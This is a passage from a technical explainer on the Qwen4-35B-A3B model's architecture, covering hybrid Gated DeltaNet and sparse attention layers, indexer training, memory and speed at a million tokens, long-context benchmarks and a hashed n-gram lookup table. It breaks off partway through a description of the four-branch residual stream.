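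The same study compared the design with a standard attention model on questions about real documents of up to 2K tokens. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6% across six tests, compared with 37.0% for the attention model. The gap was widest on FDA, a test of extracting facts from regulatory documents, where Gated DeltaNet scored 23.7% and the attention model 52.2%. Gated DeltaNet was slightly ahead on TriviaQA, whose questions a model can often answer from what it learned in training. A hybrid that alternated Gated DeltaNet with attention to the latest 2K tokens averaged 39.0% and scored 52.0% on FDA. Adding attention thus closed the gap, at least in small models and on documents short enough to fit within the attention layers' 2K-token window.

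### Why one layer in four keeps attention

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how much attention a hybrid needs by training 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. They combined six kinds of linear layer with ordinary attention, using three to 24 linear layers per attention layer, and also trained versions with no attention layers.

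The ratio of linear to attention layers made little difference to scores on ordinary language tests. Among the 340-million-parameter models, the best version with each kind of linear layer averaged between 43.6% and 45.6%, compared with 44.4% for a pure attention model, and the best Gated DeltaNet version had no attention layers. Recall improved markedly as the share of attention layers rose, as measured by RULER, a set of long-text tests. A developer who chose the ratio by short-text scores alone could therefore remove too many attention layers without noticing. Wang and colleagues recommend between three and six linear layers per attention layer to match the recall of a pure attention model, with Gated DeltaNet as one of two suitable kinds of linear layer.

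Qwen's ratio of three to one is at the low end of that range. A ratio of six to one would leave a 40-layer model with about six attention layers instead of ten and cut its KV cache by roughly 40%. Alibaba has kept three to one across a wide range of model sizes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has twelve blocks of the same kind, according to *Millie 2* (2026), which describes a phone version of that model. LMSYS counts 69 Gated DeltaNet layers and 23 attention layers in the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8.

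The Qwen team's experiment supports the use of Gated DeltaNet more than the exact ratio of three such layers to one of full attention. The team trained three 28-layer models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens each. One used full attention throughout. The other two kept it in every fourth layer and filled the rest with either Gated DeltaNet or attention limited to a window of 128 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine tests, against 51.2% for the window hybrid and 49.9% for full attention. It beat full attention on every test except EvalPlus, a coding test. Gated DeltaNet layers therefore don't appear to reduce quality on short tasks, and they may improve it. But these tests hardly measure recall from long texts, and the experiment didn't compare different ratios of hybrid layers. The team calls three to one a favourable balance of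 efficiency and quality and considers the periodic attention layers especially important for long contexts.

The position of the attention layers in the stack may matter as well as their number. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), a study of converting attention models into hybrids, treats choosing which layers keep attention as the central problem, because replacing a critical one can lower performance. Qwen spaces its attention layers evenly and trains the model that way from the start, so the other layers can adapt to the pattern.

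At a larger scale, the best evidence on recall comes from a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with full attention in every fourth layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that this version scores 99.8% on RULER at lengths up to 256K tokens and 90.1% between 512K and a million. On MRCR, a much harder test that requires retrieving one of eight similar passages from a long conversation, it scores 94.2% at 256K tokens but only 30.7% at 512K and 20.7% at a million. A model with fixed-size states in three-quarters of its layers can evidently recall well across hundreds of thousands of tokens. The sharp fall after that is hard to attribute to those states, because the last stage of pretraining used sequences of 256K tokens and the longer tests exceed that length. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, the ten attention layers read only a selection of the earlier tokens, so exact recall also depends on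 whether that selection includes the right ones.

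## Qwen Sparse Attention and how it picks tokens to reread

The ten attention layers of Qwen4-35B-A3B use Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA). They store a key and a value for every token, as ordinary attention does, but a small component called the indexer selects which tokens to read at each step.

박정환's summary of the mechanism in Qwen4-35B-A3B is based on the Hugging Face launch post. The equations come from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, which describes QSA in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Both models group tokens in fours and select at most 512 groups, so finer details, such as the number of indexer queries, are probably the same.

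### One step of the selection

At each token, the indexer multiplies the token's vector by learned tables to get four queries and one key, each with 128 numbers. These are separate from the queries and keys that the layer later uses for attention. The indexer divides the text so far into groups of four consecutive tokens and averages the keys in each group. It rescales the average to a standard size and rotates it to mark the position of the group's first token. It averages before rotating because keys rotated by different amounts would partly cancel out.

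Each complete group then gets a score:

score of group *m* = the sum of max(0, *qₕ·kₘ*) over the four queries *h*

Here *kₘ* is the group's averaged key. The formula sets negative match scores to zero, so a poor match with one query can't cancel a good match with another.

The layer uses the averaged keys only to select the 512 groups with the highest scores. It then looks up the 2,048 tokens in those groups individually and adds up to three tokens from the last, unfinished group. Ordinary attention runs over these tokens, at most 2,051, with their original keys and values.

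The text about Maria and the question *Where was she born?* together make 13 tokens, or three complete groups and a question mark. With invented numbers, the scores at the question mark could be:

| Group | Matches with the four queries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maria was born in | 1.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.0 | 1.5 |
| New York City . | 2.0, 0.4, −1.1, 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Where was she born | 0.2, 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 | 1.0 |

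If the layer could select only one group, it would read *New York City*, the full stop and the question mark. It can select 512 groups, so it reads the whole text here, and QSA gives the same result as ordinary attention for any text of up to 2,051 tokens.

All the attention heads in a layer share one selection, but each of the ten layers makes its own selection for each new token. The only recent text that the published formula always includes is the unfinished group. When a token completes a group, even that group is read only if it ranks among the top 512. The Gated DeltaNet layers probably supply most of the nearby context.

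### The cost at a million tokens

A text of 1,048,576 tokens has 262,144 groups. The layer selects 512 of them, so attention reads about one token in 512. The table below shows how many multiplications one layer performs for one new token, assuming Qwen4 kept the 16 attention heads of the February model.

| Tokens in the text | Share read | Scoring the groups | Final attention | Ordinary attention |
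|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | all | 0.3 million | 17 million | 17 million |
| 8,192 | 1 in 4 | 1 million | 17 million | 67 million |
| 131,072 | 1 in 64 | 17 million | 17 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 512 | 134 million | 17 million | 8.6 billion |

For each token, the final attention takes a constant amount of compute once the text exceeds 2,048 tokens. Scoring takes more compute as the text grows, and at the full length it takes eight times as much as the final attention. Over a whole prompt, doubling the length roughly quadruples the scoring work. Scoring tokens in groups of four cuts that work to a quarter but doesn't change how it grows.

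Storage also grows, because the layer has to keep the tokens it skips in case it may have to read them for the next token. The index adds 128 numbers for every four tokens, about 3% on top of the keys and values. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) explains that QSA reduces computation and reading but doesn't save memory.

In the Qwen team's measurements at a million tokens, QSA processed a prompt 7.6 times as fast as ordinary attention and generated text 4.9 times as fast. The gains started at 64K tokens. These figures cover only the attention layers, so the whole model speeds up by less. They are also well below the 57-fold saving in the table's last row, because the table omits the time it takes to rank 262,144 scores, and because a graphics processor fetches scattered tokens less efficiently than consecutive ones.

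Scoring can dominate processing time in other models. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which inspired QSA, scores every token separately. *ADIndex* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that DSA's indexer can take 54.2% of the processor's time on a 128K-token prompt. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, merges every four keys into one before scoring, as QSA does. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) found that indexing still took 98% of the time the model's sparse layer spent on a 10-million-token prompt. The paper proposes sorting keys into a tree of clusters so that each query scores only a few branches.

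### How the indexer learns

Next-token prediction provides little training signal for the indexer. A group is either in the top 512 or not, so a small change in its score usually leaves the output unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust the score. The Qwen team therefore trained the indexer of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to imitate the model's own full attention.

The team first froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. For each token, the team added up the attention shares from all heads and used the largest value in each group as the indexer's target. It then switched the model to attending only to selected tokens and trained everything together, for 8,000 steps on about 200 billion tokens. During this stage, the indexer was trained to match the targets only within the groups it had selected.

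Using the largest value favours groups with a single important token. Suppose one group has attention shares of 0.30, 0, 0 and 0, and another has four shares of 0.10. Taking the largest share ranks the first group higher, even though the second has the larger sum. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2026) compares the two targets for a related method that also selects groups of four. Its model scored 65.0% on the RULER tests at 128K tokens with the largest value as the target and 61.7% with the sum.

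### What the Qwen team tested

The team chose the design by testing models the same size as Qwen4-35B-A3B. With groups of four, the model matched full attention on RULER, and the indexer took about a quarter of the time it needs without grouping. Having two attention layers share one selection only halved the indexer's time, and the model scored below full attention. The two layers probably need different tokens, since three Gated DeltaNet layers lie between them.

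Four indexer queries were enough. When the team had the model attend only to selected tokens right after the first training stage, scores clearly fell and recovered only with joint training, so the rest of the model evidently has to adapt to attending to fewer tokens.

The team then compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with and without QSA. On eight tests of general ability, it averaged 76.8% with QSA and 75.9% with full attention. These scores are weak evidence about the selection, since many of the questions probably fit within 2,051 tokens, where QSA leaves nothing out. Two long-text retrieval tests are more informative. On these, QSA stayed within about 1.2 points of full attention up to 256K tokens and scored higher beyond that.

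The multi-token prediction module also uses QSA, but it reuses one selection for all the tokens it drafts in a round. The main model accepted drafts averaging 4.07 tokens, compared with 4.06 with full attention. Work on DSA suggests that this reuse is safe because neighbouring tokens' selections overlap. Qi and colleagues examined the selections of 16 neighbouring tokens in prompts of about 128K tokens. Together, these selections could have covered up to 32,768 different tokens, but the maximum they covered ranged from 4,486 to 22,688, depending on the layer.

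Qwen4-Max, the closed flagship, also places one QSA layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers, as 박정환 (2026) reports in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. His account of the announcement outlines the indexer and adds no measurements of QSA in isolation.

### Its nearest relatives

DSA and Native Sparse Attention (NSA) both come from DeepSeek, and Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) comes from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Kubicek and colleagues compare all three with QSA:

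| Method | Unit it selects | Basis of the score | How the selector learns | Longest text in its developers' accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSA | Four tokens | Average of four index keys | Imitates full attention | 1 million tokens |
| DSA | One token | The token's own index key | Imitates full attention | 128K tokens |
| NSA | A block of tokens | A learned summary of the block | Next-token prediction | 64K tokens |
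| MoBA | A long block of tokens | Average of the block's attention keys | Next-token prediction | 1 million tokens |

DSA is the closest to QSA. It also reads 2,048 tokens and uses nearly the same scoring formula, but gives each indexer query a learned weight. Its selection is more precise because QSA, as Raschka notes in *Qwen Sparse Attention*, has to read all four tokens in a group even when only one is relevant. However, DSA's index is four times as long. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), a report on a later design, describes DSA's quality at 128K tokens as nearly lossless.

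NSA and MoBA use larger blocks, so scoring takes even less compute. NSA makes up for some of the lost detail by also attending to compressed summaries of the text and a window of recent tokens. In both methods the model trains with sparse attention from the start, so it needs no teacher. Imitation suits a developer who wants to convert an existing full-attention model, as the Qwen team did near the end of pretraining.

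### One relevant token among three irrelevant ones

Averaging can hide a single important token. Suppose one token in a group of four has an attention score of 5 before the exponential, the other three have 0, and all four tokens in another group have 2. Ordinary attention would give the first group about five times as much weight as the second, since *e*⁵ + 3 is about 151 and 4*e*² is about 30. But the first group's average score is 1.25 and the second's is 2, so a selector that uses averages ranks the wrong group higher.

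Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Lost in a Few Heads*, worked out when this happens. A selector that averages over four tokens can miss a relevant token with a score between 3.4 and 8. Against the same competing group, a selector that averages over 32 tokens and selects blocks of 64, as in one family of models they studied, can miss one with a score between 6.2 and 64. So small groups reduce the problem considerably.

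QSA's indexer could learn to give unimportant tokens short keys, so that averaging hides less of a relevant token's key, though nobody has shown that it does. This could work because the indexer rescales keys only after averaging them, so longer keys have more influence on the average. Suppose the relevant token's key is (4, 0). If its three neighbours each have the key (0, 0.4), the average is (1, 0.3), which points almost the same way as the relevant key. If they each have the key (0, 4), the average is (1, 3), and most of the match is lost.

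Zhang and Chen measured the failure in several models but did not test QSA. Their main test hides one requested item among many similar ones:

| Model and method | Length | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, blocks of 64 | 64K | 97.1% | 54.1% |
| NSA-8B, NSA | 16K or more | 98.1% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, DSA | 128K | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Another team made NSA-8B by converting an existing model, so its score is weak evidence of how a model that DeepSeek trained with NSA from the start would perform. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, three of the 64 key-value heads caused nearly all of the loss, and restoring full attention in those three raised the score to 97.5%. DSA scores each token separately, so a token can't get lost in an average.

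The closest measurement of QSA itself comes from the OneRec Team, which added different selectors to the same frozen 1.9-billion-parameter model and trained only the selectors. On RULER at 128K tokens, full attention scored 66.3%, DSA 65.4% and QSA 61.4%. An ideal selector, which ranked groups of four tokens by the model's actual attention, scored 66.2%. Reading tokens in fours therefore barely lowered the score, and QSA's loss came from how it scored the groups. The loss may be smaller in Qwen's own models, because Qwen trains the whole model to work with the selection.

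### More than 2,048 scattered tokens

Suppose a question depends on payments by 3,000 customers, listed far apart in a ledger. Each relevant token then takes up a whole group, so a layer can read only 512 of the payments at one step, not 2,048. The ten layers could read different payments, but nothing in their training encourages this.

This failure is inferred from the design, and the model has ways around it. It makes a new selection for each token it writes, so it can go through the ledger in parts and note down what it finds. Earlier tokens may also carry some of the information already, since the model made a separate selection for each token in the prompt when processing it.

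Retrieval tests suggest that the token budget is seldom the main problem. With the OneRec Team's ideal selector, 4,096 selected tokens and a window of 1,024 recent ones made up 3.9% of a 128K-token text but received 83% of the attention. Cutting the selected tokens to 512 lowered the RULER score only from 66.2% to 64.7%. But most of these tests involve finding a few facts, and at a million tokens QSA reads only about 0.2% of the text.

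### A sum over a whole document

Adding up every payment in the ledger is harder still, because no payment is more relevant than another. Full attention can weight them all equally and compute their average. QSA has to leave most of them out, and the average over the groups it selects may not represent the rest.

Related methods lose accuracy on tasks of this kind. The OneRec Team asked models for the most frequent words in a text of 128K tokens. A model using the team's method of selecting groups of four scored 26.7%, compared with 45.0% for the model it started from. The new model also compressed the memory of its other layers more heavily, so the selection may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and Chen found a smaller loss on a similar task at 32K tokens, from 51.6% with full attention to 45.5% with block selection. They then restored full attention in the three heads that had been missing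 single tokens. This can help a model find one fact, but it lowered the score on the counting task further, to 33.9%.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with QSA averaged 99.6% on RULER between 128K and 256K tokens. If the team ran all 13 standard tasks, which include two on word frequency, none can have scored below about 95%. Between 512K and a million tokens the average was 93.0%, so the model could have failed one task almost completely. Finding frequent words is also easier than adding up payments, because a common word is likely to stand out even in a sample, while missing one payment makes the total wrong. QSA's failure on exact sums is therefore still an inference, but a user can avoid the risk by having the model write a short program to do the addition.

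## What a native context of a million tokens means in practice

The context window of Qwen4-35B-A3B is 1,048,576 tokens, or 2²⁰. A figure like this can stand for four different claims. Suppose a programmer gives the model an entire code base and asks questions about it:

- **The software accepts the length.** The program that runs the model takes in all the files without rejecting the request or cutting it short.
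- **Training covered the length.** The developer trained the model on texts this long, so it doesn't meet such distances between tokens for the first time in use.
- **The model can find a fact anywhere in the text.** It can quote the one line that sets the login timeout.
- **The model can reason over all of the text.** It can work out whether any sequence of function calls leaves a file locked, which may depend on dozens of files.

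None of these guarantees the next. Even accepting a million tokens depends on the machine, because the operator sets a limit to fit the available memory. 박정환 mentions a setup for the RTX 5090 that caps the cache at 32,768 tokens, one thirty-second of the window. "Native" implies some training at long lengths but doesn't indicate how much.

### Position encoding and YaRN

The April model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has a native window of 262,144 tokens and reaches about 1.01 million with YaRN. Qwen4's window is only 4% longer than that extended window, so the main difference is that Qwen4 supports this length natively.

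The dot product of a query and a key contains no information about how far apart the two tokens are. Attention layers usually add it by rotation. They treat pairs of numbers in part of each query and key as points on a plane, and rotate each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated pairs then depends on the difference between their rotation angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. Some pairs rotate quickly as position increases, which helps distinguish neighbouring tokens, while others rotate very slowly, which helps distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones.

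Suppose, for illustration, that one pair makes a full turn every 100 tokens and another every 2 million. In training texts of 262,144 tokens, the fast pair passes through every angle more than 2,600 times, but the slow pair never turns further than 47°. In a text four times as long, the slow pair reaches 189°. Training didn't cover the angles between 47° and 189°, so the model's attention scores at those distances can be badly wrong.

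YaRN slows down the slow pairs. With an extension factor of 4, the slow pair in this example takes 1,048,576 tokens to turn 47°, so every angle occurred in training. YaRN leaves the fast pairs alone, because slowing them would shrink the angle between neighbouring tokens from 3.6° to 0.9° and blur the local word order. It slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts. A longer text also spreads attention over more tokens, so YaRN concentrates the shares by multiplying the scores by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², where *s* is the extension factor. This multiplier is about 1.3 for a factor of 4.

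This takes little or no further training, but the slow pairs distinguish distances only a quarter as finely. Serving software also tends to apply the same factor to short texts, which can slightly worsen the model's output, so users generally turn YaRN on only when they need it.

YaRN also doesn't affect the parts of the model that don't use rotation. The decay gates in the Gated DeltaNet layers learn during training how long to keep information, and training only on shorter texts doesn't teach them to keep it for a million tokens. Qwen4's indexer has a similar problem, because it must choose from four times as many groups at the full length as at 262,144 tokens. Training on long texts can improve all of these parts together.

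Suitable texts are scarce, however. A million tokens of unrelated web pages would teach a model little about distant connections. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba extended the context of an earlier model series from 128K tokens to a million. The company synthesised long training data, lengthened the sequences in stages during pretraining, and fine-tuned the models in several more stages.

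### The memory a million tokens needs

At 16 bits per number, Qwen3.6's ten attention layers need 20 KiB of cache per token, the same as the February model's. The table below assumes that Qwen4's ten attention layers kept the same heads. Their index adds 640 bytes per token.

| Stored for one text | 262,144 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 5 GiB | 20 GiB |
| Index | 0.16 GiB | 0.63 GiB |
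| Gated DeltaNet state | 0.06 GiB | 0.06 GiB |
| Total | 5.2 GiB | 20.7 GiB |
| Keys and values if all 40 layers used attention | 20 GiB | 80 GiB |

If a user turns on multi-token prediction, each attention layer in that module adds about 2 GiB at the full length. Qwen's claim of a small cache is true in comparison with a model that has attention in every layer, but not with Qwen3.6, which needs slightly less memory for the same text because it has no index. Qwen3.6-27B, the dense model of that generation, needs far more. wal.sh's *Qwen3.6 and the KV Cache Constraint* (2026) puts its cache at about 64 KB per token, or 64 GiB for a million tokens.

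One published setup gives a rough check on the assumption about Qwen4's heads. RigBase's *RTX PRO 6000* (2026), an entry on a site that collects speed measurements from privately owned machines, describes the model on a workstation card with 96 GB of memory. With 8 bits per number, the card has room for about 3.4 million tokens of cache. At 10 KiB per token, the cache would take up 35 GB, which fits beside the weights. If Qwen4 stored twice as much per token, the cache would take up 70 GB and leave too little room for the main model, which needs about 35 GB at 8 bits. The cache therefore can't be twice as large as assumed, though it could be smaller.

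That setup accepts up to a million tokens per request and serves up to 16 requests at once, but all requests share the same 3.4 million tokens. The card can therefore hold three full-length texts, or 16 texts of about 212,000 tokens each.

Storing the cache in fewer bits lets the same memory hold more tokens. On a pair of RTX 3090 cards, switching from 16 to 8 bits raised the capacity from 386,103 to 684,195 tokens and slowed generation by 4–9%, according to RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026). The capacity grew by a factor of 1.77 rather than 2, presumably because some of the data stayed at its old size. wal.sh describes a more aggressive method, TurboQuant, which uses 3.5 bits per number and would reduce the 20 GiB of keys and values to 4.4 GiB. With randomness turned off, a 35B Qwen model using TurboQuant produced the same output as with a 16-bit cache. The method was still untested on agent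 tasks that require exact retrieval from more than 100K tokens back, where users with million-token texts would need it most.

Actual memory use also depends on the software. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same attention settings as Qwen3.6, wal.sh cites a measured increase of about 800 MB between 4,096 and 65,536 tokens. This falls between the calculated increases of 0.63 GB at 8 bits and 1.26 GB at 16 bits. But oMLX's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-oQ4*, a set of measurements from an Apple M1 Max, shows peak memory rising from 19.9 GB at 1K tokens to 36.7 GB at 200,000. That is about 84 KB per token, four times the calculated size of the cache, probably because the peak includes copies and temporary working data. At the same rate, a million tokens would need more than 100 GB in total, so the calculated figures are better treated as a minimum.

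### Reading a code base of 65,000 lines

For agent tasks, according to Unsloth's guide, Qwen suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning and 131,072 for the final response. A user who reserves both has 655,360 tokens left for input. At roughly ten tokens per line of code, that is enough for about 65,000 lines, a medium-sized application without its outside libraries. The cache for such an input takes up about 13 GiB at 16 bits.

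RigBase's *DGX Spark* (2026) reports how fast Qwen4 reads prompts on the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The speed was 5,378 tokens per second for a 32K-token prompt and 4,655 for a 256K-token prompt. The last two rows of the table are extrapolations in which the time per token keeps rising at the same rate.

| Input in tokens | Average speed in tokens per second | Time before the answer starts |
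|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5,378 (measured) | 6 seconds |
| 262,144 | 4,655 (measured) | 56 seconds |
| 650,000 | 3,800 (estimated) | 2.9 minutes |
| 1,048,576 | 3,200 (estimated) | 5.5 minutes |

The RTX PRO 6000 processed a 32K-token prompt about five times as fast as the Spark. If longer prompts slow it in the same proportion as the Spark, it would read a million tokens in about a minute. Alibaba had reported a similar time on its own servers two years earlier. In November 2024 it released Qwen2.5-Turbo, a closed model with a million-token window, and said sparse attention had cut the wait at full length from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds (quoted by Willison in *Qwen*).

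Older open models slow down much more on long inputs. On an M4 Max, a faster Apple chip, oMLX lists Qwen3.6 as reading 1,379 tokens per second at 32K tokens and 508 at 200,000, a drop of 63%. Generation fell from 60.9 to 12.1 tokens per second. Qwen4 on the Spark lost only 13% of its reading speed between 32K and 256K tokens. The machines and programs differ, so the new attention layers may not account for all of the difference. InsiderLLM ran both models on the same card, but only up to 8K tokens. In that test, prompt processing slowed by 11% for Qwen4 and 12% for Qwen3.6. Similar results are expected at that length, since the Qwen team found gains from sparse attention only from 64K tokens.

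A long wait matters most for the first question. If the programmer asks a second one about the same files, the software can reuse the stored cache and process only the new text. Agents depend heavily on this reuse, because each step resends the whole history with a little added at the end. *vLLM 联合 AMD 验证* (杨, 2026) reports a median input of 142K tokens in AgentX, a benchmark dataset of agent sessions, with more than 96% of the tokens repeated from earlier steps. At the Spark's speed, processing such an input from scratch would take about 28 seconds, but processing the new 4% would take just over one second. The median is also well within the April model's native window, so ordinary sessions of this kind benefit from more efficient attention at 100K tokens and above, and only unusually long ones need the million-token limit.

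### How long-context tests work

In the oldest kind of test, a tester plants a fact, often called a needle, in a long text and asks the model to retrieve it. The tester repeats this at different depths and text lengths. The difficulty depends on the fact and the text around it, as the Gated DeltaNet results showed. Qwen2.5-Turbo already scored 100% on a passkey test at a million tokens in 2024, so passing this easy version no longer distinguishes a good long-context model.

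RULER adds harder tasks to these searches. Some require the model to return several planted facts. In another, a chain of assignments, such as *A = 417*, *B = A* and *C = B*, is scattered through the text, and the model must list every variable that equals 417. The word-frequency tasks test aggregation, because the model has to combine evidence from the whole text.

In MRCR, the eight similar passages might be poems about rain that the user requested at different points in the conversation. If the user then asks for the third one again, the model has to find the poems and keep track of their order.

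Other tests require reasoning over real documents. In AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, each question draws on a set of documents that averages about 100,000 tokens, and the answer doesn't appear in any single passage. Whole code repositories can serve the same purpose if the tester puts every file in the prompt. Most coding benchmarks instead let an agent search the repository and open files as needed. A high score on these shows that the agent can navigate a large code base, but the model may never have had more than a small part of the code in its context window at once.

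### What the tests have found

Recall can collapse abruptly at some length. Wizwand's *Long-context recall on NIAH Single-3*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from January 2026 for small models on the long-identifier task:

| Model | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 100% | 98.4% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| KL-LS (Gated DeltaNet), 3B | 99.0% | 51.0% | 24.8% | 11.0% |
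| HypeNet + HALO, 2B | 87.2% | 72.6% | 44.8% | 48.8% |
| Jet-Nemotron, 2B | 84.0% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |

The model with the best score at 32K tokens ranks well below HypeNet at 128K, so a tester can't extrapolate from short texts to long ones. All four models are far smaller than Qwen4, so their exact scores are weak evidence of how it would perform.

A long advertised window doesn't guarantee good reasoning within it. Wizwand's *Long Context & Context Learning on AA-LCR* lists a score of 58.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has a native window of 262,144 tokens. NVIDIA advertises a million tokens for its Nemotron 3 models, yet the similarly sized Nemotron-3-Nano scored 35.9% and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super 58.3%. Even the best of these models failed about 40% of the questions, on inputs of roughly 100,000 tokens. Some of those failures are probably reasoning errors that would also occur with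 a short text. Separating them from failures caused by length would require asking the same questions with only the relevant passages in the prompt.

The August preview, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is the closest relative of Qwen4 with detailed scores up to a million tokens. Beyond 512K tokens, the version with full attention still scored about 90% on RULER, but its MRCR score at a million was only 20.7%. A model that found all eight similar passages in MRCR and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time and get some partial credit when wrong. At the full length, the preview could usually find a distinctive fact but could barely tell similar ones apart. Qwen4-35B-A3B may do better if Alibaba trained it on sequences longer than the preview's 256K tokens, as its native window suggests, but it has fewer than a third as many parameters, which could lower its scores.

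Outside tests of Qwen4 are few and easy. A hobbyist known as Tech2wild, whose results RigBase lists, planted facts in texts of 250K and 420K tokens. The model found them in three out of three tries at each length, in two software setups, and the longer test took about a minute. Tech2wild had stored the experts in 4 bits, and the longer test also used an 8-bit cache, so neither compression destroyed the model's recall. But 420K tokens is only 40% of the window. Three passes out of three are also weak evidence, since a model that finds the fact only 37% of the time would pass all three tries about once in 20 such tests. Repeating the test in another setup adds little, because the setups differ mainly in how the software drafts tokens. RigBase's entry for the RTX PRO 6000 does set the limit to a million tokens, but it lists speeds and no recall scores.

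A company that wants to rely on the upper half of the window can run a stricter test by planting about 59 facts in its own documents and asking the model for each one. If the model finds them all, the company can be 95% confident that it finds at least 95% of such facts. With all the facts in one million-token text and a reusable cache, a DGX Spark would read the text once, in five or six minutes, and each further question would add only the time it takes to answer. Reading a new text of that length for every question would take more than five hours in total. The test would be more informative if the facts were similar, such as 59 account numbers for customers with nearly the same name, because the preview's scores fell furthest on that kind of task.

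## The n-gram lookup table and the four-branch residual

The n-gram table and the gated residual both change the information available to each layer. The table supplies stored information about short phrases, and the residual carries it, along with every layer's output, through the rest of the model.

### Looking up *New York City*

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. If each word is one token, the software looks up the bigram *York City* and the trigram *New York City* when the model reaches *City*.

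A table with a row for every possible n-gram would be far too large, because a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion bigrams and 15 quadrillion trigrams. The software therefore uses hash functions, fixed formulas that convert any n-gram into a row number. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of formula used in Engram, DeepSeek's forerunner of Qwen's table. Such a formula multiplies each token's number by a constant and combines the products with XOR, which compares two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ.

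In a toy table with 11 rows, let *York* be token 12 and *City* token 5. Multiplying them by the constants 3 and 7 gives 36 and 35, whose XOR is 7, so the bigram uses row 7. A second hash with the constants 5 and 9 gives 60 and 45, whose XOR is 17. The table has no row 17, so the formula takes the remainder after division by 11, and the bigram uses row 6.

Qwen4 hashes each of the two n-grams in eight ways, as Kellogg explains, so it reads sixteen rows. Each row has 128 numbers, and the software joins the rows end to end into one vector of 2,048. The size of the table follows from these figures:

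- It has 20.5 billion ÷ 128, or about 160 million, rows.
- At 16 bits per number, it takes up 20.5 billion × 2 bytes, or 41 GB.
- Each token needs 16 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes (4 KiB) from it.

Adding rows to the table doesn't increase the amount read per token. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) counts 320,001,536 rows in the table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the August preview, or just over 20 million for each of its sixteen hashes. Qwen4's table has half as many rows, so each hash probably has its own section of about 10 million.

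The lookup depends on the exact tokens. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalisation or a leading space, which shrinks its vocabulary by 23%. The Qwen team tried this and found no consistent benefit, so *New York City* and *new york city* probably use different rows in Qwen4.

Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, compares the flagship's 328 billion n-gram parameters to a cache that saves the results of repeated calculations. The comparison fits the table's purpose, but training sets the table's rows, and the software adds none during use.

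### When two phrases share a row

Two n-grams collide when a hash gives them the same row. In the toy table, the first hash sends both *York City* and the pair of tokens 3 and 2 to row 7. The pair's products are 9 and 14, and their XOR is 7. The second hash sends the pair to row 7 but *York City* to row 6, so the two bigrams collide only under the first hash.

Collisions are unavoidable in the real table. If the training text contained a billion different trigrams, about 100 of them would share each row in a section of 10 million. About 800 other trigrams would then each share one of the eight rows for *New York City*, but the chance that even one of them shares a second row is less than 1 in 3,000. The eight rows together therefore identify the phrase almost perfectly, though no single row does.

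Training also favours common phrases, because it can adjust a phrase's rows each time the phrase occurs in the training text. *New York City* therefore has far more influence on a shared row than a trigram that appears twice. The model then multiplies the joined vector by a learned matrix, which sums contributions from all sixteen rows. Whatever the eight trigram rows have in common builds up in this sum, while unrelated content from other phrases partly cancels out. Rare phrases benefit less because more common ones may dominate most of their rows.

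An n-gram can be ambiguous regardless of hashing. The name of the English football club York City uses the same bigram rows as the end of *New York City*. The trigram rows help tell the two apart. A gate then sets how much of the lookup the model uses, based on the rest of the text. It scales all sixteen rows together, so it can reduce the effect of a misleading lookup but can't remove a single bad row from an otherwise good lookup.

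### Four branches instead of one

In most language models, each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. With an ordinary residual stream, the vector after Qwen4's last layer would be the token's starting vector plus 80 stage outputs, two from each of the 40 layers. This makes deep models easier to train, because the training signal can reach early layers without passing through every calculation in between.

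The drawback is that all the outputs share one vector. The model rescales this vector to a standard size before each stage, so every addition reduces the relative weight of earlier ones. A detail the first layer added can be hard to recover 30 layers later.

Qwen4 keeps four vectors of 2,048 numbers for each token instead. These are the four branches, and each begins with the token's starting vector. The equations in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* show how a stage uses them in the preview model:

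input = (*g₁n₁* + *g₂n₂* + *g₃n₃* + *g₄n₄*) ÷ 4

new branch *i* = old branch *i* + *sᵢy*

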